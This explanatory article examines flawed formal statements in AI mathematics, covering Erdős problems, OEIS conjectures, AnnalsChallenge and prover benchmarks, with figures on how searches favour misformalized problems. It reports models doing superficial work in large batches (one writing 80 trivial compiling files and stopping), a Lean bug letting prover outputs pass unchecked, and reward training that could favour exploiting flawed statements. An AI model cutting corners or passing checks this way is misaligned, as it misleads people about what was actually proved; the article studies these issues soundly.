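The team led by Google DeepMind that found 13 solutions among 700 "open" Erdős problems also counted how often its AI system solved something other than the intended problem. As Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report, they ran an agent called Aletheia on the problems from 2 to 9 December 2025. Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical prose, without Lean, and uses an AI checker to discard bad solutions. The checker let through 212. Mathematicians found 12 of these impossible to mark clearly as right or wrong, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended, and graded the other 200:

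| Grade | Solutions | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Nearly four in five of the 63 correct solutions did not solve the intended problem. Feng and colleagues say the most common cause was an ambiguous term. For example, the n-th term of the "convolution" of sequences f and g can be the sum of the products f(i)g(j) over all pairs with i + j = n, or over all pairs with i × j = n, depending on the definition. Bloom's site states its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. Other cases came from copying errors or omissions on the website or in Erdős's papers.

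The count of 50 therefore does not measure how many of the 700 problem statements were faulty. Many of the 50 were clear to a person who had read the site's definitions, and the count leaves out any faults in the problems that Aletheia did not solve.

A Lean statement would have prevented some of these misreadings, because its definitions are fixed before the solver starts. However, the person who writes the statement can still choose the wrong definitions.

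The team spent the longest on the last stage, which was checking whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it really answered the question. The number of apparently new solutions fell from as many as nine to four, in every case because of earlier literature rather than an error in a proof.

#### Problem 75

Feng and colleagues describe one of the misstated problems, Problem 75, in detail. It concerns an infinite graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, which means that ℵ₀ colours are not enough to colour it. The question is whether the finite parts of such a graph can still all contain large *independent sets*, which are sets of vertices of which no two are joined. Specifically, for every ε > 0, each part with n vertices should contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices, provided n is large enough.

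Aletheia answered "yes" with a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson had published in 2020. For any function f, however fast it grows, the theorem provides a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which, for every k ≥ 3, any subgraph that needs k colours has at least f(k − 3) vertices. Aletheia took f(x) = 2^(2^x), so a subgraph with n vertices needs at most about log log n colours. Vertices of the same colour form an independent set, so the most common colour gives one with at least about n/log log n vertices, which is more than n^(1−ε) for large n.

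This is a correct solution to the problem as listed, though experts already knew that it followed from Lambie-Hanson's theorem. After consulting some of them, the team learned that the listed problem was not the intended one. Erdős had misstated the problem in a 1995 paper, and the website had copied his statement accurately.

The problem statement lacked a limit on the size of the graph. Feng and colleagues correct a stronger form of the problem, in which the independent set must contain at least a fixed share of the n vertices, by requiring the graph to have ℵ₁ vertices as well as chromatic number ℵ₁. Aletheia had also produced a solution to the uncorrected stronger form, in which the team repaired one invalid step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra axiom about infinite sizes. That solution used a graph with more than ℵ₁ vertices, which the corrected problem does not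 allow.

That graph's vertices are pairs (x, y) with x < y from a very large ordered set, and (x, y) is joined to (y, z). Any n vertices include an independent set of size at least n/4. If we put each element into group A or group B at random, each pair has a 1 in 4 chance of having x in A and y in B, so some choice of groups gives at least n/4 such pairs. No two of these pairs are joined, because the shared element would have to be in both groups.

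A 1982 paper by Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi contains essentially the same argument. Erdős is unlikely to have meant the question as the 1995 paper states it, since he had already helped to answer that question. This is stronger evidence of a mistake in the statement than its triviality alone, but finding it required someone who knew the 1982 paper.

### Three different faults

These cases involve three faults that people can easily confuse, because each ends with an AI system solving a supposedly hard problem with surprisingly little effort:

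| Fault | Example | What a valid proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation: the Lean differs from the source | The extra hypothesis in Problem 124 | Usually the source's problem, though not here, because the proof did not use the hypothesis |
| Wrong source: the text differs from what its author intended | Problems 728 and 75 | The intended problem, once people agree on what it is |
| Correct statement, undeserved reputation | Problems 397 and 1089 | Nothing |

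No statement in the last row needs correcting. Aletheia found a simple counterexample for Problem 397, which people later noticed was a variant of a problem from a 2012 contest used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, although its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Feng and colleagues say the problems they resolved were labeled "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult. Such solutions still count, and only the claim that the problems were hard needs to be withdrawn.

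The easy version of Problem 124 could belong in either of the last two rows, depending on what Erdős knew. Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder problem in mind, knew the short argument for the easy one, and miswrote the question in 1997. In that case the source was wrong, and Aristotle rediscovered something Erdős already knew. But the 1996 paper does not mention the short argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that all four authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have meant exactly what he wrote in 1997, and Aristotle may have answered a real, if easy, question of his.

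## Why does an AI search over many statements turn up the flawed ones?

A well-posed hard conjecture has conditions that rule out easy answers. Goldbach's conjecture excludes the number 2, the 1996 version of Problem 124 excludes the 1s, and Problem 128 counts only induced subgraphs. If the formal statement omits one of these conditions, an easy answer works. An AI system that attempts every statement in a collection will therefore settle many of the flawed ones quickly and fail on most of the faithful ones, so flawed statements can make up a much larger share of its successes than of the collection.

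### How large the effect is

Suppose a collection has 1,000 statements, 30 of which contain a flaw that makes them easy to settle. If an AI system settles all 30, along with 2.5% of the other 970, or about 24, it has about 54 successes. Only 44% of those are genuine, even though 97% of the statements in the collection are sound.

In general, let w be the share of statements that are flawed and easily settled, and let s be the share of the remaining statements that the system settles. The genuine share of its successes is

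s(1 − w) / (s(1 − w) + w).

If s rises to 20% and w stays at 3%, the system has 194 genuine successes and the same 30 flawed ones, so 87% are genuine. As a rule of thumb, most successes are genuine only if s is larger than w:

| Share of faithful statements settled (s) | w = 1% | w = 3% | w = 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 71% genuine | 45% | 25% |
| 10% | 91% | 76% | 57% |
| 20% | 95% | 87% | 73% |

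The 3% comes from the audit by Firsching and colleagues, in which 3 of 100 statements were weaker than intended. None of those 100 was an open conjecture, so the rate for open conjectures could be quite different. Even for the kind of statement they sampled, 3 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%. At s = 2.5%, the genuine share would be 81% at the low end of that range and 21% at the high end.

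Another four statements in the audit were unprovable. A system that may also prove the negation can succeed by disproving a false statement, so these four could be counted too, which would raise w to 7%. But AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 statements in repeated runs, so those four were not easy for it to refute.

The formula also treats w as fixed, but w depends on the system. A flawed statement may be too hard for a weak prover and easy for a strong one, so w tends to rise with s. Corrections lower w again.

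For open conjectures, s is now well above 2.5%. When Firsching and colleagues first ran three Google DeepMind systems on FC100OpenSet1, a random sample of 100 open conjectures, no system settled any of them. By November 2026 the project had reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved, three of them because the answer was already in the literature. Leaving out those three, s would be 14%, and if w is still 3%, about 82% of successes are genuine. But the 14% combines the work of many people and systems, and a single run would settle fewer.

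### Flaws that make a statement impossible

Some flaws have the opposite effect and hide what a system can do. The early Lean version of Problem 274 required the same answer for every group, and neither answer was provable. A system that attempts such a statement uses up its budget and records a failure, even if it could have solved the intended problem. Because failure on an open conjecture is expected, it doesn't draw attention to the flaw as failure on a known theorem might.

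This error distorts a list of successes less. If 4% of the faithful statements in the example above became impossible, the system would have 23 genuine successes instead of 24. The 30 flawed and easy statements more than double the total.

The wasted effort can still be expensive. Epoch AI let each model spend up to $300 per problem in its Erdős benchmark, and every failed attempt by GPT-6 Astra in the main run reached that limit.

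### AlphaProof Nexus on the Erdős problems

In early February 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, on all 353 formal Erdős statements in the collection. The system starts from a Lean file that contains a theorem and a `sorry`. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes part of a proof and revises it when Lean returns error messages. The model can also send small gaps in the proof to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. Several copies of the model share a pool of unfinished proofs, and a cheaper model ranks these so that the copies build on the most promising ones. A much simpler version, without AlphaProof or the shared pool, later proved the same nine statements, though it cost more to run on the hardest ones.

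Software confirmed that the AI had not altered the theorem, and experts then compared each solved statement with the original problem.

Tsoukalas and colleagues say that the agent identified several misformalizations, and give as examples Problem 125 and the first part of Problem 741, which both depended on the meaning of "density". If w had been 3%, the agent should have settled about 11 flawed statements. The actual number was probably lower, because AlphaProof already routinely checked the collection and people had fixed many of the easiest flaws. But the nine are what remained after checks and corrections, so we can't tell from them how many proofs the experts set aside.

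The first part of Problem 741 concerns a set A of whole numbers whose pairwise sums have positive density. The question is whether A can be split into two parts such that the sums within each part also have positive density. According to Epoch AI, the agent showed that the answer is "no" for natural density and "yes" for upper density, while the question for lower density is still open.

A search also favours easy statements when the Lean is right. The 353 statements include separate parts of problems and variants of differing strength, and an agent that tries them all will tend to settle the weaker ones. Epoch AI regraded the nine successes in September 2026 and found that they came from seven problems, four of them unambiguously resolved:

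| Erdős problem | Statements settled | Result for the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152 and 846 | 3 | Resolved |
| 26 | 1 | Resolved, through a variant posed by Tenenbaum |
| 741 | 2 | Listed as solved, but part (i) depends on the kind of density |
| 12 | 2 | Two of three parts settled |
| 138 | 1 | Only a variant settled, though Erdős posed that too |

Problem 12 is about sets of whole numbers in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones. The first two parts concern how dense such a set can be, and a solution to the second also solves the first. The agent proved them separately because the collection listed them separately. After the team shared the proofs, it emerged that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper answers both. The third part, whether the reciprocals of such a set can have an infinite sum, is still open and seems difficult.

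The two statements from Problem 12 are sound, and their proofs answer questions that Erdős asked. But "nine open Erdős problems" sounds like nine separate problems, all fully solved.

### 492 conjectures that AI put into Lean

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the agent on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where people were much less involved in writing the statements. From 2,649 open conjectures, Gemini selected 500 that seemed interesting, not famous, and suitable for automated proof. A Gemini-based agent then wrote them in Lean, and a software upgrade eliminated eight.

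As a safeguard, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that each Lean definition gave the right first few terms of its sequence before it could attempt the conjecture. This check can catch a badly defined sequence, but not a conjecture that covers one number too many, such as the one an AI system disproved with n = 0.

AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly formalized and not previously proved. This wording leaves unclear whether the reviewers also rejected some proofs. *OEIS Open* interprets it as meaning that they found no misformalizations. That would be surprising, because the 492 statements include at least two flawed ones that other AI models settled for about a dollar or less, and AlphaProof Nexus could probably have settled those too. It is more likely that the reviewers rejected some proofs and the 44 are those that remained.

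#### The same statements, without a review

For *OEIS Open*, published in August 2026, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI gave the 492 statements to general-purpose language models and asked them to prove either each statement or its negation. The models had Lean, a text editor and a command line, but no internet access. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random subset of 100, with a limit of $200. Neither an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate agent made a difference to the scores.

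Adamczewski did not recheck the statements. *OEIS Open* argues that the risk is fairly low because conjectures about integer sequences mostly use whole numbers and elementary operations, not objects that depend on long chains of Mathlib definitions. This is a good reason to expect fewer errors from unfamiliar definitions. But nearly half of the recorded errors in Formal Conjectures are wrong quantifiers, wrong connectives or dropped conditions, which can occur in a statement about any subject. *OEIS Open* acknowledges that some of the 492 statements are probably wrong.

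The formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Here the overall success rate is known, so the genuine share is 1 minus w divided by that rate:

| Share flawed and easily settled (w) | Flawed statements among the 492 | Genuine share of the 147 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15 | 90% |
| 7% | 34 | 77% |
| 14% | 69 | 53% |

The first two values of w come from the audit of Formal Conjectures, where people review every statement. An AI system wrote these 492 statements several months before *OEIS Open* appeared, so the true value of w could be higher for them. Even so, most of the 147 successes are probably genuine, because the models settle so many statements.

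*OEIS Open* reports that a simple agent resolved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus, 147 against 44. But people had reviewed only the 44. Subtracting 15 to 34 flawed statements from the 147 leaves 113 to 132, which is still 2.6 to 3 times as many. The general-purpose models are therefore well ahead, though the exact ratio means little.

Adamczewski also ran all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions through a second proof checker. It rejected the proofs of five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual technical defect, and accepted two proofs that the first checker had rejected for lack of computing resources. The corrected score is 144. The second checker would not have detected a well-formed conjecture about the wrong sequence.

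### The false disproof of A379240

That happened with a conjecture about sequence A379240. On 24 August 2026 Adamczewski announced the results on SeqFan, a mailing list about integer sequences. Less than three hours later, Antti Karttunen replied that the disproof for A379240 was "certainly false", because the AI had confused sequence A376418 with A129251. Karttunen advised everyone to check the results by hand before celebrating.

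Adamczewski confirmed that both cases were misformalizations. The Lean proofs were valid, but the statements they refuted differed from the original conjectures. The proof for A379240 cost less than a dollar.

The mistake could have spread, because a contributor had already started recording some of the benchmark's results in the encyclopedia, where readers might see "disproved" without looking at the Lean statement.

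Adamczewski advised scepticism about any conjecture that an AI settles for less than $5. This follows from the selection effect, since an AI search settles the easiest flawed statements first. By contrast, a $56 disproof concerned a bound that Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured in 2013 for sequence A232616. The bound fails at n = 550,172, and proving this required a large certified computation.

However, price is only a guide to what to check first. The models cost an average of $6 to $10 per settled conjecture, so many sound proofs probably cost less than $5. In Epoch AI's benchmark, GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős Problem 74 in all six attempts, once for $47, although Bloom had chosen that problem partly because it seemed difficult. A correctly stated problem may simply be easy for a new system.

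AI can also help with the checking. In *OEIS Open*, one model attempts a proof from the formal statement, and another then writes a plain-language summary with access to the encyclopedia entry. In the n = 0 case, the second model detected the mismatch between the statement and the entry. McNeil suggested adding a category alongside "proved" and "disproved" for results where the AI itself detects that something has gone wrong. This would take little extra work because the summaries already exist, but it would miss any flaw that the summarizing model fails to detect.

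### Counting the proofs, or training on them

Such results typically reach the public as a list of successes with a low price, as in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. The price of a few hundred dollars per problem covers the successful runs but, according to Tsoukalas and colleagues, leaves out the considerable cost of finding which problems were tractable. If each of the 353 statements had cost even $300, the search would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per success. Epoch AI, which includes failed attempts, estimates roughly $10,000 per resolved problem.

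Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that people announce AI successes in mathematics but not failures. Epoch AI compares such announcements to "a numerator without a denominator". Tsoukalas and colleagues and *OEIS Open* both give the number of statements attempted. Reports on searches over unproved statements should also include the number of accepted proofs that people later rejected because the statement was wrong. Readers could then calculate the genuine share from the search's own results instead of relying on a value of w from an audit of solved problems.

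Statements can instead be checked before the search. For each problem in Epoch AI's benchmark, Bloom selected the best available Lean statement or reviewed a new one. In the main run, GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models settled none. Two flawed statements could have doubled the best score, so the result depends heavily on Bloom's review.

Flawed statements could cause a different problem if developers used the proofs as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Lean proofs suit this because the kernel can check millions of them without human help. But the kernel also accepts proofs of flawed statements, so training could strengthen whatever produced them.

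Repeated attempts make the imbalance worse. Suppose the system in the first example settles its 30 flawed statements on every attempt, but each of its 24 faithful ones only once in ten attempts. If it tries every statement once per round, it earns an average of 30 rewards from flawed statements and 2.4 from faithful ones, so about 93% of its reward comes from flawed statements.

Some training methods avoid part of this problem by comparing attempts at the same statement, so the system learns nothing from a statement when every attempt succeeds. It would still learn from flaws that it finds only some of the time, and so might get better at looking for gaps in the wording. That skill is useful, since mathematicians also test edge cases, but it is different from the ability to solve hard problems. Every rewarded proof would still be valid. These are predictions from arithmetic, since AlphaProof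 Nexus and the models in *OEIS Open* were not learning from their successes during these runs.

### Using the search to find errors

A search that turns up flawed statements is useful to the people who maintain a collection. Firsching and colleagues report that inspecting automated proofs and disproofs "primarily reveals misformalizations", and they consider finding a flawed statement valuable in itself.

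In the first example, a reviewer who reads statements at random finds 3 in every 100 with a flaw that makes them easy to settle. A reviewer who reads only the 54 statements that the AI settled finds all 30 of these, which are more than half of what they read. With the stronger system, the reviewer has to read 224 statements to find the same 30, but the other 194 are solved conjectures, which someone would want to check anyway. The search doesn't help find flaws that leave a statement as hard to settle as before.

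Recognizing a flawed statement also depends on someone who knows what the problem was supposed to mean. Problem 57 on Ben Green's list asks whether two collections of functions on a group are always the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved a version with real-valued functions, and Green then told the team that he had intended complex-valued ones. The agent could not solve that version at first. A numerical calculation then suggested a counterexample on a group with three elements, the team stated it in Lean, and the agent proved that it works.

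## Do other ways of writing and checking statements leave fewer errors?

Who writes a statement seems to matter less than how many different kinds of check it goes through afterwards. Experts who write statements by hand still make mistakes, even with plenty of time and published proofs to work from. One such team had reviewed all 50 of its statements before AI audits found errors in 11. AI can draft statements much faster, but its drafts can contain faults that a specialist notices immediately.

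### Fifty theorems written by hand

AnnalsChallenge is a set of 50 theorems, each the main result of a paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal of pure mathematics. Browning and colleagues, a team of six researchers working with Kevin Buzzard, wrote the statements by hand over ten months. When Mathlib lacked a definition they needed, they usually added it to Mathlib, so that the library's reviewers saw it too.

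The team had advantages that people formalizing open conjectures usually lack. Each theorem came with a published proof, and when a paper was unclear, the team could ask its authors. Twelve authors answered questions. The team also started with the easier cases. For all 207 papers the journal published from 2020 to mid-2026, they rated how hard the main theorem would be to *state* in Lean, on a scale from 1 to 5. They formalized 36 of the 40 papers at level 1, 11 of the 37 at level 2, 3 of the 56 at level 3 and none above that. The formalized papers include 8 of the 13 in combinatorics but only 2 of the 29 on partial differential equations.

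People then reviewed every statement for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper. After this review, the team ran AI audits with Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again. The audits found nothing of mathematical significance for 32 papers and mistakes by the team for 11. For the other 7, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false.

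The audit prompt included the paper and the Lean file, with instructions to look for subtle errors in the theorem or any definition it relied on. The suggested methods were testing definitions on special cases and proving or disproving special cases of the theorem. The AI was told not to attempt the real proof, which would be a major project, but that finding a much simpler proof or disproof, and so a misformalization, would be "a wonderful outcome". The prompt combined two checks that Formal Conjectures runs separately: comparing the Lean statement with its source, and trying to prove or disprove the Lean statement alone. People reviewed every finding before accepting it.

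One of the seven gaps was in a 2025 paper by Manjul Bhargava on the Galois groups of polynomials. A Galois group describes the symmetries among a polynomial's roots, and for most polynomials it is as large as possible. The theorem limits the number of exceptions among polynomials of degree n whose leading coefficient is 1 and whose other coefficients are whole numbers between −H and H. At most a constant times Hⁿ⁻¹ of these polynomials are exceptions.

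This is false for n = 2. A quadratic is exceptional exactly when it factors as (x − r)(x − s) for whole numbers r and s. Its constant term is then rs, so counting the exceptions means counting pairs whose product is at most H in absolute value. The number of such pairs grows like H log H, which eventually exceeds any constant times H. The Lean version therefore has to require n ≥ 3. No number theorist would be misled by this omission. Another slip was leaving out the condition that a set A be nonempty in a theorem about A. Browning and colleagues call essentially all of these slips trivial.

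Firsching and colleagues count copied errors as misformalizations. The seven Lean statements probably copied the gaps in the papers, and if they did, 18 of the 50 statements (36% instead of 22%) were still misformalizations by that definition after human review.

The team fixed all the known errors before release, and by October nobody had reported another misformalization. Proofs from outside groups also give some evidence that the corrected statements are sound. AnnalsChallenge went onto a public leaderboard on 17 August 2026, and by 2 October these groups had submitted accepted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, so those 40 statements are provable. A proof can't rule out that a statement is weaker than the paper's theorem, but a drastic weakening would probably have allowed a suspiciously short proof.

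Writing statements by hand to this standard is slow. The team averaged five a month, though it also spent some of that time on Mathlib. At the same pace, formalizing the 1,642 open conjectures in Formal Conjectures would take about 27 years.

### Should AI write the first draft?

Buzzard and Alex Kontorovich had argued about the faster alternative in June 2025, in the launch thread that Firsching opened. Buzzard objected that AI drafts have no guardrails, and Kontorovich replied that editing is easier than composing. Eric Wieser was more concerned with who gets to take part. He suggested that a mathematician who knows which questions matter but doesn't know Lean might do more good by delegating to an AI than by not getting involved, though he added that such a person could also just open an issue.

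Kontorovich's own example, the Bateman–Horn conjecture, soon gave both sides some evidence. The conjecture predicts how many whole numbers n up to x make every polynomial in a given list prime. Claude had drafted a formal statement of it in about 15 seconds, and Kontorovich had edited and submitted the draft. Two days later, Will Sawin noticed that the formula left out the division by the product of the polynomials' degrees.

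The degrees matter because a number near N has about a 1/log N chance of being prime. If f has degree d, then f(n) is roughly nᵈ, whose logarithm is d log n, so the chance is d times smaller than for a number near n. For the polynomial n² + 1, the submitted version predicted about twice as many primes as it should have.

The next day Paul Lezeau saw that the statement also allowed constant polynomials. A constant is either prime for every n or prime for none, so it can't follow the predicted count. Kontorovich joked that AlphaProof could now come along and solve the conjecture "in the negative". Kontorovich then thought that a third condition had dropped out during editing, that the polynomials must all be different, but this was a false alarm. The statement collected them in a Lean finite set, which can't contain the same polynomial twice. (The same property of sets caused the second fault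 in Problem 274.)

A prover would probably have exposed the problem with constant polynomials quickly. The missing degrees would be harder to expose, because a prover would have to show that some polynomial such as n² + 1 is prime less often than the formula predicts, which is itself a hard problem. Sawin found this mistake by knowing what the formula should look like.

In the same week, Kontorovich found an error in a human-written statement. In a separate Lean project, Yaël Dillies had stated Gromov's theorem on polynomial growth without assuming that the group is finitely generated. The direct sum of infinitely many two-element groups is then a counterexample. It satisfies one side of the theorem because it is commutative, but fails the other because no finite set generates it. Dillies had followed notes that state the assumption a few lines before the theorem.

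These two anecdotes don't show which kind of author is more reliable. They fit Kontorovich's view that an AI draft can be a useful start, but also Buzzard's view of the work such a draft creates. Two other mathematicians had to correct the 15-second draft over the next three days. Kontorovich took the blame for the errors and said that checking is solely the human's responsibility.

### 805 statements in one pull request

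In early 2026 a GitHub user called ryantuck tried AI drafting on a much larger scale, aiming to formalize every Erdős problem that Formal Conjectures still lacked, then 827 of the 1,179 on the list. *Mass Formalization of Erdos Problems* (ryantuck, 2026) describes the process. A Claude or Gemini model fetched a problem's web page, wrote a Lean file, revised it until it compiled without errors, and saved the result.

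The models took shortcuts when they had many problems at once. Given about 80 in a single batch, Claude Haiku wrote 80 trivial files that compiled and then stopped. Other models worked carefully through a batch of 10 but superficially through batches of 50 to 100.

ryantuck then had the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 compare each statement with the original problem and give a confidence grade from 0 to 100%. Batch size seemed to affect this step too. Gemini 3 Pro, which took over some of the reviewing when the Claude credits ran out, made about four comments per problem in batches of 10 and two in batches of 20. By 13 February ryantuck was wondering whether to scrap the files and start again with a more consistent method.

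The proposal reached Formal Conjectures in March as pull request 3422, titled "All 1179 Erdős conjectures formalized". It contained 805 statements, written mainly by Claude Opus 4.6. A maintainer immediately proved its version of Erdős Problem 7.

Problem 7 is about *covering systems*. An integer satisfies the congruence "1 mod 4" if it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and 4 is the congruence's modulus. A covering system is a finite list of congruences such that every integer satisfies at least one. For example, 0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4, 1 mod 6 and 11 mod 12 form a covering system with different moduli. The question is whether the moduli of a covering system can be all different and all odd.

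The maintainer answered with the single congruence 0 mod 1. Every integer leaves remainder 0 when divided by 1, so this congruence covers all the integers. Its modulus is odd, and the moduli are distinct because there is only one. The answer to the question as formalized is therefore "yes".

The missing condition is that every modulus must be greater than 1. Allowing 1 makes the problem trivial, as it does in Problem 124. Guo and Sun (2004), in *On odd covering systems with distinct moduli*, include the condition when they describe the problem as a famous unsolved conjecture. A congruence with modulus n covers 1/n of the integers, and 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + 1/9 + 1/11 + 1/13 is only about 0.96, so with the condition a system would need at least seven congruences even if none of them overlapped.

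The proof took a maintainer almost no time and was for one of the first problems on the list, which was a reason to doubt that the AI review had caught even the easy faults. Still, one bad statement is weak evidence about the other 804. Checking all 805 by hand, at half an hour each, would have taken about 400 hours.

On 9 March ryantuck (2026), in *Apply AI review to Erdos problem 7*, tried adding an AI review stage on a private copy of the collection. Claude read a one-page list of review questions, wrote a report on the Problem 7 file, and then made the fixes it had recommended. Franz Huschenbeth commented that the stage was worthwhile because it had corrected a lot in the file. Huschenbeth suggested replacing the question "Is it correct?" with "Is it faithful to the source?", since a model might take "correct" to mean that the Lean compiles. Huschenbeth also suggested asking the model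 to record any ambiguity and how it resolved it, and to propose test statements for the definitions. However, the trial was not a blind test if ryantuck picked Problem 7 because the maintainer had just broken it.

Formal Conjectures did not add the whole batch. When Epoch AI assembled its Erdős benchmark later in 2026, 17 of the 65 problems it wanted still had no statement in the collection, which could not have happened if all 1,179 had been added. Formal Conjectures may have added some of the 805 individually through ordinary review.

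Epoch AI used AI to write the 18 missing statements and warned in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that errors might remain. Thomas Bloom then reviewed each one. The work was divided the same way in the pull request, but here there were few enough statements for someone who knows the problems to read them all. No such person read all the AI-written OEIS conjectures before AI systems attempted them.

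### Benchmarks of known mathematics

Errors are also common in statements of problems solved long ago. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, from June 2026, examines five problem sets that AI developers have used to test provers. miniF2F has 488 competition-level problems, and ProofNet has 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. FormalMath has 5,560 problems across both levels. CombiBench has 100 combinatorics problems, and ProverBench has 325 problems from contests, textbooks and tutorials.

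The study's main tool is a set of small programs that look for suspicious patterns in the Lean code. One, for instance, tries to prove from the hypotheses that a divisor isn't zero and reports the line if it can't, because dividing by zero in Lean gives zero. Others look for subtractions of natural numbers that might be cut off at zero, or square roots of numbers that might be negative. These reports are only warnings. A smaller number of findings either come with a proof that the statement is false or that its hypotheses contradict each other, or identify an axiom that a solver could misuse.

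Across 13 releases of the five benchmarks there were 4,833 findings, 398 of them proven. This table gives the main releases:

| Release | Problems | All findings | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected by hand | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, a Lean 4 version from November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
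| miniF2F, the same version after later fixes | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F-v2, after a detailed human audit | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's corrected version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

One FormalMath problem gives an example of a proven fault. A sequence a₁, a₂, … has the property that, for every n ≥ 1, the terms whose index divides n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version assumes the property for n = 0 as well. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 to be empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1, from which anything follows, so the Lean statement has a one-line proof.

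The other problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b. M is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and N has the same members plus the number 1, so M is strictly contained in N. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where b² − 4b comes out as 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4. N then loses 1 and 2 and begins at 5, which makes it strictly contained in M. The Lean statement that M is strictly contained in N is therefore false.

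*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns against reading the counts as error rates. For example, the later of the two miniF2F versions from the same source has more warnings than the earlier one but fewer than half as many proven faults. Half of the 398 proven findings are uses of axioms in ProverBench. An axiom in a problem file is dangerous because a solver can simply cite it, but it isn't a mistranslation. Several of the 13 releases also contain largely the same problems, so the same fault may be counted many times, and one problem can trigger several warnings.

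Besides mistranslation, the study has a category for faults in the test itself. In Lean versions before 4.20, a proof containing the command `apply?` could make the software report success on a theorem that the kernel had never checked, and at least three proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed this way. Another category covers the decay of a benchmark as Lean and Mathlib change and people publish competing repairs of it.

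Google DeepMind maintains one of those repairs. According to its Reservoir listing, it adapts miniF2F to Lean 4 and corrects both the formal statements and the informal descriptions, but the listing has no count of the changes. The study of seven miniF2F releases didn't cover it either, so there is no figure for how much better it is.

One line at the top of a Lean file can prevent some errors in statements. By default, Lean may treat an undeclared symbol as a new variable that the author forgot to introduce. This may be convenient for a person typing quickly, but if an AI translator mistypes a name, the file still compiles and the theorem is about something else. The added line turns this feature off, so the typo causes an error immediately.

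### What the numbers can be compared for

The error rate is 22% for AnnalsChallenge after human review and 14% for the audited part of Formal Conjectures. With samples of only 50 and 100 statements, this gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that volunteers make fewer errors than experts.

The material also differs. Every AnnalsChallenge statement is a research theorem, while half of the Formal Conjectures sample consists of tests, exercises and basic facts. The searches for errors differed too, since strong AI models went through AnnalsChallenge three times. The older benchmarks are even less comparable, because a program that looks for division by zero can't check whether a statement matches the intended problem. The 141 proven findings in FormalMath's 5,560 problems, about 2.5 per hundred, mostly reflect what such programs can detect.

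Comparing versions of the same set is fairer, since the problems stay the same. Human correction reduced the number of proven faults in ProofNet from five to one. AnnalsChallenge went from 18 faulty statements to no known ones. Both results support additional checking, whoever wrote the first draft.

Repairs also raise some test scores and lower others. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* corrected by hand 20 statements with proven faults, on which two provers had scored 0. One prover then solved 3 of the 20 and the other solved 2. But pass rates fell on ProofNet#, where people had restored conditions and requirements that the original left out. A benchmark can contain both faults that lower scores and faults that raise them, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that its statements are sound.

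A direct comparison of human and AI drafting would require applying the same audit to both kinds of statement on similar problems. In February ryantuck noted that an AI review of the files already in Formal Conjectures would give a standard for judging the new ones. That would be a good experiment, provided the reviewer was not told which files were new.

### Do people and AI catch different errors?

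Browning and colleagues list ten gaps in nine of the published papers. Their human reviewers found two of them. One paper defined a constant as the "least" real number in a set that has no lower bound, and the reviewers worked out from another paper by the same author that it should be the greatest. The other paper did not state that two sets had to be measurable, which roughly means having a well-defined size.

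The AI audits caught the other eight, and most involve extreme cases. A theorem fails for polynomials in zero variables, for the empty set, or when a parameter equals 1, so its logarithm is 0. People tend to skip such cases because they know nobody cares about them, but that doesn't keep an AI system that tries small values from checking them.

This is suggestive, but the AI audits came after people had already removed the faults they could see, so the AI had no chance to find or miss those. The results establish that AI finds errors that good reviewers miss, but not how many errors it would miss if it checked first.

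The result on the older benchmarks is similarly one-sided. The programs found eight proven faults in miniF2F-v2, even though people had made it by auditing miniF2F in detail.

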